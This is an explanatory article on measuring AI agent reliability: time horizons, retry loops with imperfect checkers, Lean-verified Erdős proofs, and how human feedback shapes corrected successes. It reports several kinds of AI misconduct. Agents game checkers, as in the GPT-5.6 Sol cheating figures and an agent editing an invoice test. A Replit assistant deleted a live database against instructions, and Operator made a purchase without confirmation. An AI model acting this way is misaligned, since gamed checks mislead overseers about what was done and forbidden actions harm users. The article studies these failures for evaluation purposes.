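| Constant failure rate | h | 0.32h | 0.32 |
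| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

The simplest explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. An agent could have a constant failure rate within each task, but a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 30 hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 2 hours 10 minutes and its 80% horizon about 22 minutes. The ratio is 0.16, half of what Ord's formula gives, even though the failure rate never changes within any task. Success drops below 80% at short task lengths because the agent already fails many of the hard tasks, and it stays near 50% over a wide range of longer lengths because the agent still completes most of the easy ones.

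METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ in this way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. According to Zhao (2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*), they found that a system's runs of the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. That makes the agents look more like system A, which always solves some tasks and never solves others, than a single curve would suggest. An agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes may therefore complete most 27-minute tasks every time and the rest never, rather than completing each one four times out of five.

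Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In a 2026 post that Zhao quotes, he concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that got through the first hour of a long task would be less likely to fail in the second. Zhao argues that the curves can't establish such a decline. The imaginary agent with two half-lives would produce a curve that looks as if its failure rate declined, because the tasks it can still complete at long lengths come mostly from the easy group.

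Running an agent twice on each task can show whether its failure rate is constant within a task. If it is, the chance that both runs succeed is 2^(−t/h) × 2^(−t/h), or 2^(−2t/h), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided that the mixture doesn't change with length. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, the equivalent single task is more than twice as long, and if the rate rises, it is less than twice as long.

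Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model for which the equivalent length was clearly more than double. For the leading models, the typical estimate was about 1.3 times on METR's original tasks and 1.4 times on the revised set. This suggests the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. It could also mean that a task that takes people two hours is more than twice as hard for the agent as a one-hour task. On the revised set, the result is no longer statistically clear when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed while being timed. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked the proofs and takes responsibility for them.

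A more direct approach is to score each step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The first mistake tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. These results also point to a rising risk, but they don't show that running longer makes agents less capable, because later steps often depend on earlier ones and one mistake can make every later step wrong.

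### Human time is an imperfect guide

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) varied the length and the kind of work together. The study gave ten open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 attempts were completed. The table gives averages over the ten models with the simpler scaffold. The first row counts only complete successes, and the others give partial credit for finished parts of a task.

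| Time a person would need | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 h or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete successes, all tasks | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Models varied widely around these averages. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell only from 93% on the shortest tasks to 80% on the longest, while Mistral Nemo's fell from 54% to 8%. Results on short tasks also don't show which model will do well on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 95%, but dropped to 67% on the longest, behind three models it had beaten.

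Agents did almost as well on long document tasks as on short ones. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the person spends much of that time reading. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The number of tool calls fits a model of compounding mistakes better than human time does, since an agent has fewer chances to go wrong in eight steps than in 25.

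Khanal and colleagues found a large decline in reliability as tasks get longer. They also claim that the decline is faster than compounding alone would predict, but their data don't show that this is generally true. They treat a long task as four short ones, so a model that succeeds on 75.8% of short tasks should succeed on 0.758^4, or 33%, of long ones. Qwen3 30B managed 22%, but among their other models, eight of the ten did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. The factor of four is also a rough guess, since the short tasks take up to five minutes and the long ones at least 30.

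The results offer better evidence that some agents fail early. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first part in 1% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% of attempts at the longest. Giving agents a notepad for recording observations either lowered partial-credit scores on long tasks or made no difference for all ten models. One possible reason is that keeping notes used up steps and text. The experiment capped both and also stopped agents that kept repeating themselves, so these limits may have caused a few of the failures on long tasks.

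### How firm are the time horizons?

Estimates of the longest horizons are very uncertain, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. For the same reason, the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is only "at least 16 hours". The estimates also changed somewhat when METR revised its set of tasks and switched to new testing software in January 2026, but most of the new figures for the 14 re-estimated models fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026).

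The 80% horizon is shorter, so METR has more tasks near it. But Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a small change in the success rate can move a horizon in that range by many minutes. The 80% horizons of both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fall there, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact ratios.

Cheating can matter more than either problem. An agent may satisfy the checker without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. Leaving the attempts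 out gives a figure for a model that doesn't cheat, which isn't the model people would be using.

Counting cheating as failure seems right for someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended. If an agent edits the invoice test to make it pass, the company's customers still don't get their invoices. The higher figures may give some indication of what the model could do if its developer trained it not to cheat, but nobody can rely on that ability yet.

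METR has since tried to test longer and less tidy work. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

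The original tasks avoid most of these difficulties. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that software can score all of them automatically, that none involves working with other agents, and that few tightly limit resources. METR acknowledges all three points. A success rate on such tasks may not carry over to an office where a colleague changes the requirements halfway through. Naam argues similarly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than projections from METR's chart.

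## What turns many failed attempts into a success?

Software can score all of METR's original tasks, and the same kind of software makes retrying useful. The billing agent's fourth repair was useful only because the first three had failed a test. If the script had run the agent four times without testing the repairs, the programmer would have had four repairs and no way to tell which worked.

### The loop and its checker

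In a retry loop, the system produces an attempt and a checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the system tries again, either from scratch or by revising the rejected work. The loop stops when the checker accepts an attempt or the budget of time, money or attempts runs out. If the budget runs out first, the system should report failure rather than submit its latest attempt. Each revision also needs its own check, and Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends treating it as a new candidate so that no earlier verdict is applied to unchecked code.

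Checkers differ in the mistakes they make. A proof assistant such as Lean is exact, because any proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. Unit tests, such as the programmer's invoice test, are partial, because they run a program only on chosen inputs. A human or model judge can accept a wrong answer that reads well or reject a right one that is hard to follow.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the checker matters. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On a set of mathematics problems with no automatic checker, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. To pick a final answer, the researchers tried taking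 the most common one, which misses a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts, and using a second model to score the answers. The best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

The software tests had faults too. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same program could pass the tests on one run and fail them on the next. In a set of competitive programming problems, the tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues could check.

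### What a fallible checker lets through

Let p again be the chance that an attempt is right. Let a be the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. On any attempt, the checker accepts a right answer with probability pa and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Retrying makes the checker more likely to accept an answer eventually, but for a given task, an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first.

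Iyengar (2026) calculates the chance that the loop ends with a right answer within N attempts in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* by multiplying the share above by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pa + (1 − p)f is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. The table uses p = 0.1 and a checker that accepts every right answer.

| Attempts allowed | f = 0 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
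| 5 | 41% | 37% | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 34% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 36% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 36% |

With f = 0.2, twenty attempts are enough to reach the ceiling of 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the loop almost always ends with a wrong answer that the checker passed.

The harder the problem, the better the checker has to be, and odds make it easier to work out how good. At p = 0.1, the odds that an attempt is right are 1 to 9, and acceptance multiplies them by a/f. A checker that passes every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty raises the odds to 20 to 9, so 69% of accepted answers are right. For 99% to be right, the checker can pass only about one wrong answer in 900. At p = 0.6, it can pass one in 66.

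A checker that rejects correct answers does the most harm when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied an agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of software bugs with one attempt each. Adding a model that rejected doubtful repairs cut this to 25.1%, because the agent had no other repair to submit when the model rejected a correct one.

### Why more attempts can make things worse

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this ceiling on short programming problems. They kept the programs that passed a benchmark's original tests and ran a much larger set of tests on them. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

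Iyengar's results on the same benchmark are compatible with this, even though the original tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. A strong model's mistakes are presumably subtler, so a larger share of them pass the tests, but it makes fewer of them. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, 97% of accepted programs are right, compared with 88% when p = 0.1 and f = 0.015. Because f differs between models, an evaluator has to measure it again whenever the model changes.

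Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong answers among accepted ones grows with the number of attempts. The formula doesn't show this growth because it describes one task at a time, whereas across many tasks the later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. Suppose, as in the earlier mix, that a model has a 50% chance on half the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest, and that the checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Then 87% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right, compared with only 18% of those accepted on the tenth. An answer that passes after many rejections should therefore be trusted less than one that passes early.

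Stroebl and colleagues counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with nothing subtracted for the attempts themselves. When the loss was large enough, it was best to make no attempts.

On a single task with a fixed p, the agent should keep trying if accepting a solution does more good than harm on average, and otherwise it shouldn't start. The limit of about five attempts comes from the mix of tasks. After a few attempts, most of the remaining tasks are ones where the agent is more likely to pass the tests with a wrong solution than to find a correct one.

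These experiments used models that are now old, and Stroebl and colleagues studied only code. But the limit applies to newer models too. A newer model can raise p and a better checker can lower f, but more retries don't change either one.

### Can a model check its own work?

Many tasks have neither a proof assistant nor a good set of tests, so developers often use a model as the judge. Iyengar analysed eight such judges on 500 mathematics problems. On average, they accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At these average rates, a judge's acceptance less than doubles the odds that an answer is right, so a 10% chance of being right would rise to only 17%.

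Adding judges didn't help on these problems, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of right answers accepted from 93% to 96%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine verdicts raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts per question. The answers came from a Llama 3.1 model, and current judges may well do better.

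A model also tends to be too lenient when it judges its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for each model's general leniency. This may be partly because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model checked wrong answers that it had not written. It accepted 31% of the most plausible ones, 11% of those that were easier to spot and 2% of those unrelated to the question.

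Training can make models better at judging their own solutions. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much more accurate after practising that task, whereas training only on producing solutions barely helped. An agent can also run a test instead of relying on its own judgement. When the billing agent tried its repair on an invented customer, the missing invoice was evidence that didn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own code.

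An agent's decision to submit is a check on its own work, but sometimes an uninformative one. Jarmak describes tests of four models on 50 coding tasks in which one model submitted work in every trial, although an external checker found that it had solved only 44% of them. Because the model always submitted, its decision to do so gave no information about whether the work was right.

### How the retry budget changes a headline

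With an exact checker, f is practically zero and the ceiling disappears. The number of problems solved then depends on how much someone will spend. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, has published unusually complete records of this for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help, on a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could test drafts in Lean while working, so a single attempt might include a great many rejected proofs.

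A separate program then compiled the submission from scratch, confirmed that its statement was identical to the original and reran the proof through Lean's core. These checks stop an agent from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or from assuming the result. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Lean surely contains bugs, but wrong proofs that pass should be extremely rare.

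GPT-6 Astra, in a version OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68 conjectures and the other four models solved none. Epoch also ran Astra on the problems again, less systematically and often with larger budgets. How many problems "AI has solved" depends on which attempts count:

| What counts | Problems solved, of 68 |
|---|---|
| Astra, one attempt each, at most $300 | 2 |
| The same run, including a solution that cost $405 | 3 |
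| All of Epoch's attempts with Astra | 5 |
| Anyone's solutions up to 29 October 2026 | 17 |

OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when the run took place, so Epoch used the prices of an older model. Those were about half as high, which allowed Astra to spend more than intended and produce the $405 solution. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and left that solution out of the score.

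Astra solved two of the five problems on every attempt, one in all six and the other in all four. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and each of the remaining two in one of three. Every solution to the three problems it solved less reliably cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. Astra may therefore have benefited more from longer attempts than from additional ones, although Epoch varied both at once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

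Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, between two and five at each, and solved none. That doesn't show that any particular problem was beyond it, because a system that can solve a problem one time in five would still fail three attempts in a row about half the time. But Astra can't have had that success rate on many of the 56, or it would have solved some. Others have since solved at least twelve problems that went unsolved in Epoch's attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, credits many of the solutions to OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs.

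Readers usually can't work out a success rate because, as Tao complains in a remark quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, "successes are announced and failures are not". Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language, is an exception, since its developers reported running it on 700 Erdős problems. Experts then had to judge the results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists 13 problems as addressed, of which five solutions seemed new and eight were already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four autonomous solutions. The number of successes out of 700 can therefore range from four to 13, depending on what counts as a success.

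Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten earlier proofs by Astra. Confirming the match can be difficult when the question is ambiguous. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), when an AI system solved that problem, the statement on the website was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another problem where an agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open.

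Requiring proofs in Lean can also exclude correct mathematics. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it can write the argument in Lean. An OpenAI model's proof resolving a famous Erdős problem about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. The scores may therefore understate what the models can do.

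### When one success is enough

A proof of an old conjecture is just as valid after fifty failed attempts as after none. Epoch spent money and computing time on the failures, but they did no damage, and Lean caught them all. Under those conditions, one success is enough, so a system with a low p can still be very useful.

Other work is less forgiving. Since a success takes 1/p attempts on average, it brings an average of

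1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p

failures. At p = 0.1, that is nine failures per success. At p = 0.9, it is one failure for every nine successes, which may still be too many. If an agent issues refunds and a wrong one loses the company $50 on average, each correct refund comes with about $5.60 of losses.

A checker can prevent only the damage that would happen after the check. Suppose p is 0.1 and the checker passes 5% of wrong answers. Of the nine failures per success, an average of 0.45 get through. If a failure does harm only when somebody relies on the result, as with a faulty proof or an untested repair, only those 0.45 can do harm. If the attempt itself does the harm, as with a wrong refund, all nine count, because the money has gone before the checker sees the mistake.

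Retrying can even make a failure worse. Jarmak describes an agent that completes an action but crashes before recording it. Its replacement finds no record of the action and repeats it, so a customer might get two refunds. Giving each refund its own identifier fixes this, because the payment system can then recognise the second request as a repeat.

Failures also differ in severity. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its severity, and contrast a harmless formatting error with deleted files. They cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Retrying would not have undone either action. Restoring a database requires a backup, and in an incident Jarmak analyses, whatever could damage the original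 could also reach the backup.

This is why the same agent can be acceptable as an assistant and unacceptable unattended. If the programmer reviews each repair before installing it, a failure she catches wastes only the time she spent reading it. On average, she reviews 1/p repairs for each good one. With ten-minute reviews and p = 0.1, a good repair takes 100 minutes of her time, and she might do better to fix the bug herself. At p = 0.6, it takes about 17 minutes. An unattended agent saves her the reviews, but any bad repair its automatic checks miss reaches the customers.

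Companies can sometimes limit the harm from failures by checking an action before it happens. An agent could draft a refund, and a separate program could compare it with the order before any money moves. A wrong draft then does about as little harm as a failed proof, and the agent can try again. A person may have to approve each action that no program can check in advance, until the agent has a long enough record. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, so that a good record with refunds doesn't give it permission to delete accounts.

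## How much of a corrected success belongs to the person correcting?

A person who rejects an agent's drafts gives it information, even if she never explains what is wrong. Suppose a student knows nothing about a four-option question and picks an answer at random. Each time he is wrong, the teacher says "wrong, try again", and he crosses off that option and picks another. His chance of having found the right answer is 25% after one try, 50% after two, 75% after three and 100% after four. On a test of 100 such questions, he would reach a perfect score after about 150 rejections, and everything he learned about the answers would have come from the teacher.

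### How much information is in "wrong"?

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so finding the right answer among four takes log₂(4) = 2 bits. The first "wrong" cuts the options from four to three, which is log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits. The second cuts them from three to two (0.58 bits) and the third from two to one (1 bit), for a total of 2 bits. If the student is right the first time, the word "right" supplies both bits.

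A person who selects the right answer from k candidates supplies up to log₂(k) bits, which is about 1.6 bits for three candidates and 10 for a thousand. A single correction can supply as much. If the fault could be on any line of a 1,000-line program, naming the line supplies about 10 bits.

The number of bits doesn't determine who deserves the credit. Whoever wrote the multiple-choice question had already narrowed the possible answers to four. Similarly, when the programmer rejects two repairs to her billing software and accepts the third, she is choosing among three changes that the agent selected from a vast number of possible ones.

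A person who says only "wrong, try again" can also multiply the success rate by no more than the number of attempts allowed. Suppose the person allows up to k attempts and gets a right answer with probability P. A script could send the same message after every answer, right or wrong, and then submit one of the k answers at random. It would succeed with probability at least P/k, so the person does at most k times better. The student reaches this limit exactly, with a success rate of 25% with the script and 100% with the teacher. With three attempts at a proof, a person can at most triple the success rate, so a system whose drafts are right one time in a million would still almost always fail.

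### The Clever Hans argument

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to be able to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner. People who knew the answer tensed as they watched the hoof and, without realising it, moved slightly at the right number of taps. Hans kept tapping until he saw this movement, so the questioner determined which number he stopped at.

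Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks something similar can happen when people prompt a language model repeatedly. In Communications of the ACM, he argued that the model only produces guesses and is steered, perhaps unintentionally, by a person who knows which solutions are right. The credit for any accuracy then "belongs squarely to the human in the loop". For example, someone might ask "are you sure?" only after wrong answers. A model that changes its answer whenever it is asked this will seem to have found its own mistakes.

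One reason Kambhampati thought models were guessing was that their planning depended on familiar words. Kambhampati's *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems about stacking blocks, but only one of 600 when the actions had misleading names. All five people in a preliminary study solved a disguised problem.

The argument is weaker when the person doesn't know the answer. Kambhampati himself doubts that repeated prompting is relevant when the person can't verify the result. But people can often recognise an answer they couldn't have found. The programmer may have no idea what is wrong with the date function and still see that February's invoice is missing. Her rejections give the agent information, but she can't be leading it to a repair she doesn't know. In Epoch's test on Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two open ones with no questioner to lead it.

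The argument is also weaker when the AI could not have reached the answer by chance after a few rejections. Two bare rejections can't explain a success on a problem with billions of possible answers, because of the limit of k, unless the person tried many problems and reported only the one that worked. Corrections have no such limit, because someone who knows the solution can reveal it piece by piece.

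### Knowing which answers are wrong

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* measured how much it helps to know which answers are wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions, reviewed their own answers and tried again, up to twice. In one version, the models reviewed every answer. In the other, the researchers used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right.

| | First answer | After reviewing every answer | After reviewing only wrong answers |
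|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The models wrote all the criticism in both versions, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the answer key. On the common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 scored 48 percentage points higher with the answer key than without it.

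Those questions had five options each, so the researchers also calculated what each model would score if it kept its first answer and, when that was wrong, guessed at random from the remaining options. With two guesses per wrong answer, GPT-3.5's score would rise to 87.9%, close to what it achieved by reviewing its work, and GPT-4's to 91.0%, higher than it achieved by reviewing. With four guesses, both would reach 100%. The improvement on these questions is therefore not evidence that the models could correct themselves. The mathematics results are better evidence of ability, because a random number would almost never be right.

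The table also shows that models changed right answers when challenged. The instruction told them to review the answer and "find problems" with it, which implies that it had some. In one example, a man eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days, then wrongly identified a mistake and changed the answer to $37.50. GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single review. A person with the answer key would not have challenged those right answers, so she would not have seen how easily the model changed them.

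Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, varied the feedback GPT-4 received after a failure. GPT-4 had to colour the points of 100 small graphs so that no two linked points had the same colour, with up to 15 retries on each graph.

| What happened after a wrong colouring | Graphs solved, of 100 |
|---|---|
| No retry | 16 |
| GPT-4 criticised its colouring and decided when to stop | 1 |
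| GPT-4 criticised its colouring, but an exact checker decided when to stop | 40 |
| An exact checker said only that the colouring was wrong | About 40 |
| An exact checker named one conflict | About 40 |
| An exact checker listed every conflict | About 40 |
| No feedback; the checker searched 15 separate answers for a right one | 40 |

When GPT-4 judged its own work, it produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs but never recognised one as correct. In 39 cases, it reported conflicts that didn't exist.

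The exact checker raised the score from 16 to about 40, but the details it gave made no measurable difference. GPT-4 did act on those details, fixing the conflict 94% of the time when the checker named just one. When falsely told that a correct pair of points was in conflict, it also changed them 94% of the time. Changing one point can create a conflict elsewhere, which may be why these fixes didn't increase the number of complete solutions.

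Extra attempts also had a limited effect. With a 16% chance of solving each graph, GPT-4 would have solved about 93% of them in 15 independent attempts. Most of the graphs seem to have been too hard for it, whatever feedback it received.

These results support part of the Clever Hans argument. The gain came from allowing several attempts and stopping when a checker accepted one, not from GPT-4 learning from criticism. But the checker was a program that verified colourings without access to a solution, and GPT-4 still had to produce each correct one.

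### When explanations help

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) got a different result in an experiment on code, reported in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They took 40 programs written by GPT-4 that had failed their tests and asked 16 programmers to explain the faults, collecting two explanations for each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. For comparison, it also wrote repairs from its own explanations.

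With GPT-4's explanations, 33.3% of the repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6% with the programmers' explanations. GPT-4 was told in both cases that the program had failed, so the difference comes from the content of the explanations. Only two of the programmers' 80 explanations included code that GPT-4 could copy. Their explanations were more accurate, with seven obviously wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. The programmers were also slightly more likely to suggest a large change, such as treating the problem as a different kind of puzzle.

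This may be why the explanations helped here and not in the graph experiment. Feedback that two linked points share a colour identifies a symptom, which the model could remove in many ways. A programmer who says the whole approach is wrong rules out many bad repairs.

The two success rates also give a partial answer to how much of a corrected success depends on the correction. Let P₁ be the success rate with the programmers' explanations and P₀ the rate without them. The share of successes that would have failed without them is at least

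(P₁ − P₀) / P₁.

In this experiment, the programmers' share is (52.6 − 33.3)/52.6, or 37%. The true share could be higher, because some explanations may have spoiled repairs that would otherwise have worked, and each of those losses cancels out a gain in the totals. The share rose with difficulty, from 31% on introductory problems to 58% on job-interview problems and 75% on competition problems. Even with the programmers' help, GPT-4 was unreliable on competition problems, where only 15% of its repairs worked.

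A repair can need both the programmer's explanation and GPT-4's ability to write the code, so a 75% share for the programmer doesn't leave 25% of the credit for GPT-4.

Explanations help more when they come from a better source, even if that source is another model. Olausson and colleagues found that weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model explained the fault. When a model explained its own faults, repairing was often no better than writing new programs. For GPT-4, ten programs with one repair each did 5% better than 20 new programs, but two programs with ten repairs each did 3% worse than 22 new ones. A user who keeps correcting one bad draft may therefore do better to ask for a new one.

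### Do newer models still need the explanation?

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared bare rejection with detailed feedback on newer models. After each wrong answer, a model received either "the answer is wrong" or an explanation from GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The researchers hid the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. After up to ten rounds on problems from AIME, a school mathematics contest, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points more than with bare rejection. This gain is weak evidence of how well the model would do alone, because an explanation written from the solution can give away most of the steps.

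The researchers made this comparison only with Llama models. The simulated-user test by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues comes closer to repeating it with a reasoning model, GPT-5, which works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 also did better when given an explanation than when told only that it had failed.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a weak, much smaller one, Qwen3-8B, try to improve flawed answers with or without simulated user feedback. They created the flawed answers by having Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in answers to 500 difficult questions. One kind of error removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account.

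| Model and task | Without the explanation or feedback | With it | Share of successes that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, introductory programming | 43% | 62% | At least 31% |
| GPT-4, competition programming | 4% | 15% | At least 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, contest mathematics | 47% | 73% | At least 36% |
| GPT-5, computer tasks | 56% | 63% | At least 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% | At least 10% |
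| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 43% | 78% | At least 45% |

The rows come from different experiments and can't be ranked against each other. In place of the feedback, GPT-4 got its own explanation, Llama and GPT-5 were told only that they had failed, and the last two models were only asked to improve the answer. But the last two rows share the same task, and the stronger model depended much less on feedback. Gemini may have had an advantage because it planted the errors itself.

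Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used remarks from real conversations, where feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain because a model judged whether each problem was fixed, and people agreed with its judgments only weakly. The researchers had first discarded about half of the real remarks, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, because those remarks wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question.

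Using a model to judge the revised answers can hide what the user contributed. In cases where Gemini fixed the problem only when it had feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which revision was better. It chose the fixed answer in 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real errors. A company that relied on such a judge might conclude that its users' corrections were useless even though they had fixed real faults.

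### Why good corrections sometimes fail

Jiang and colleagues found that even detailed guidance often isn't enough to steer a model to the right answer. On the strong version of the Clever Hans argument, a person who knows the answer should be able to do this. They tested five models, including Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, on nine sets of tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models finished below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback, by 15 to 25 points on AIME and by 3 to 8 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

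The researchers then had another model classify why the two Claude models failed on the problems they never solved. Across four sets of tasks, the feedback was clear and accurate in 63% to 100% of these failures. Faulty feedback caused most of the rest. People checked a sample of the classifications and agreed with 96% of them.

On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong. One of the tests, MMLU Pro, has up to ten options per question, so a student who crossed off each rejected option would get every question right within ten answers. Both Claude models still got some questions wrong after ten rounds of explanations.

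Repeating rejected answers is only part of the problem. When the researchers generated 25 answers at a time from two Llama models and discarded those already rejected, the results improved but still fell short. Raising the temperature to make the answers more varied barely helped. The models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps didn't explain the failures either.

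A model can keep a wrong answer despite good feedback, or abandon a right one after a baseless challenge. Both tendencies make it harder to judge a success that follows a correction. The person may have supplied the answer if the model agrees with everything, while a model that resists corrections may have needed a lot of help with a problem that another model would have solved after one remark.

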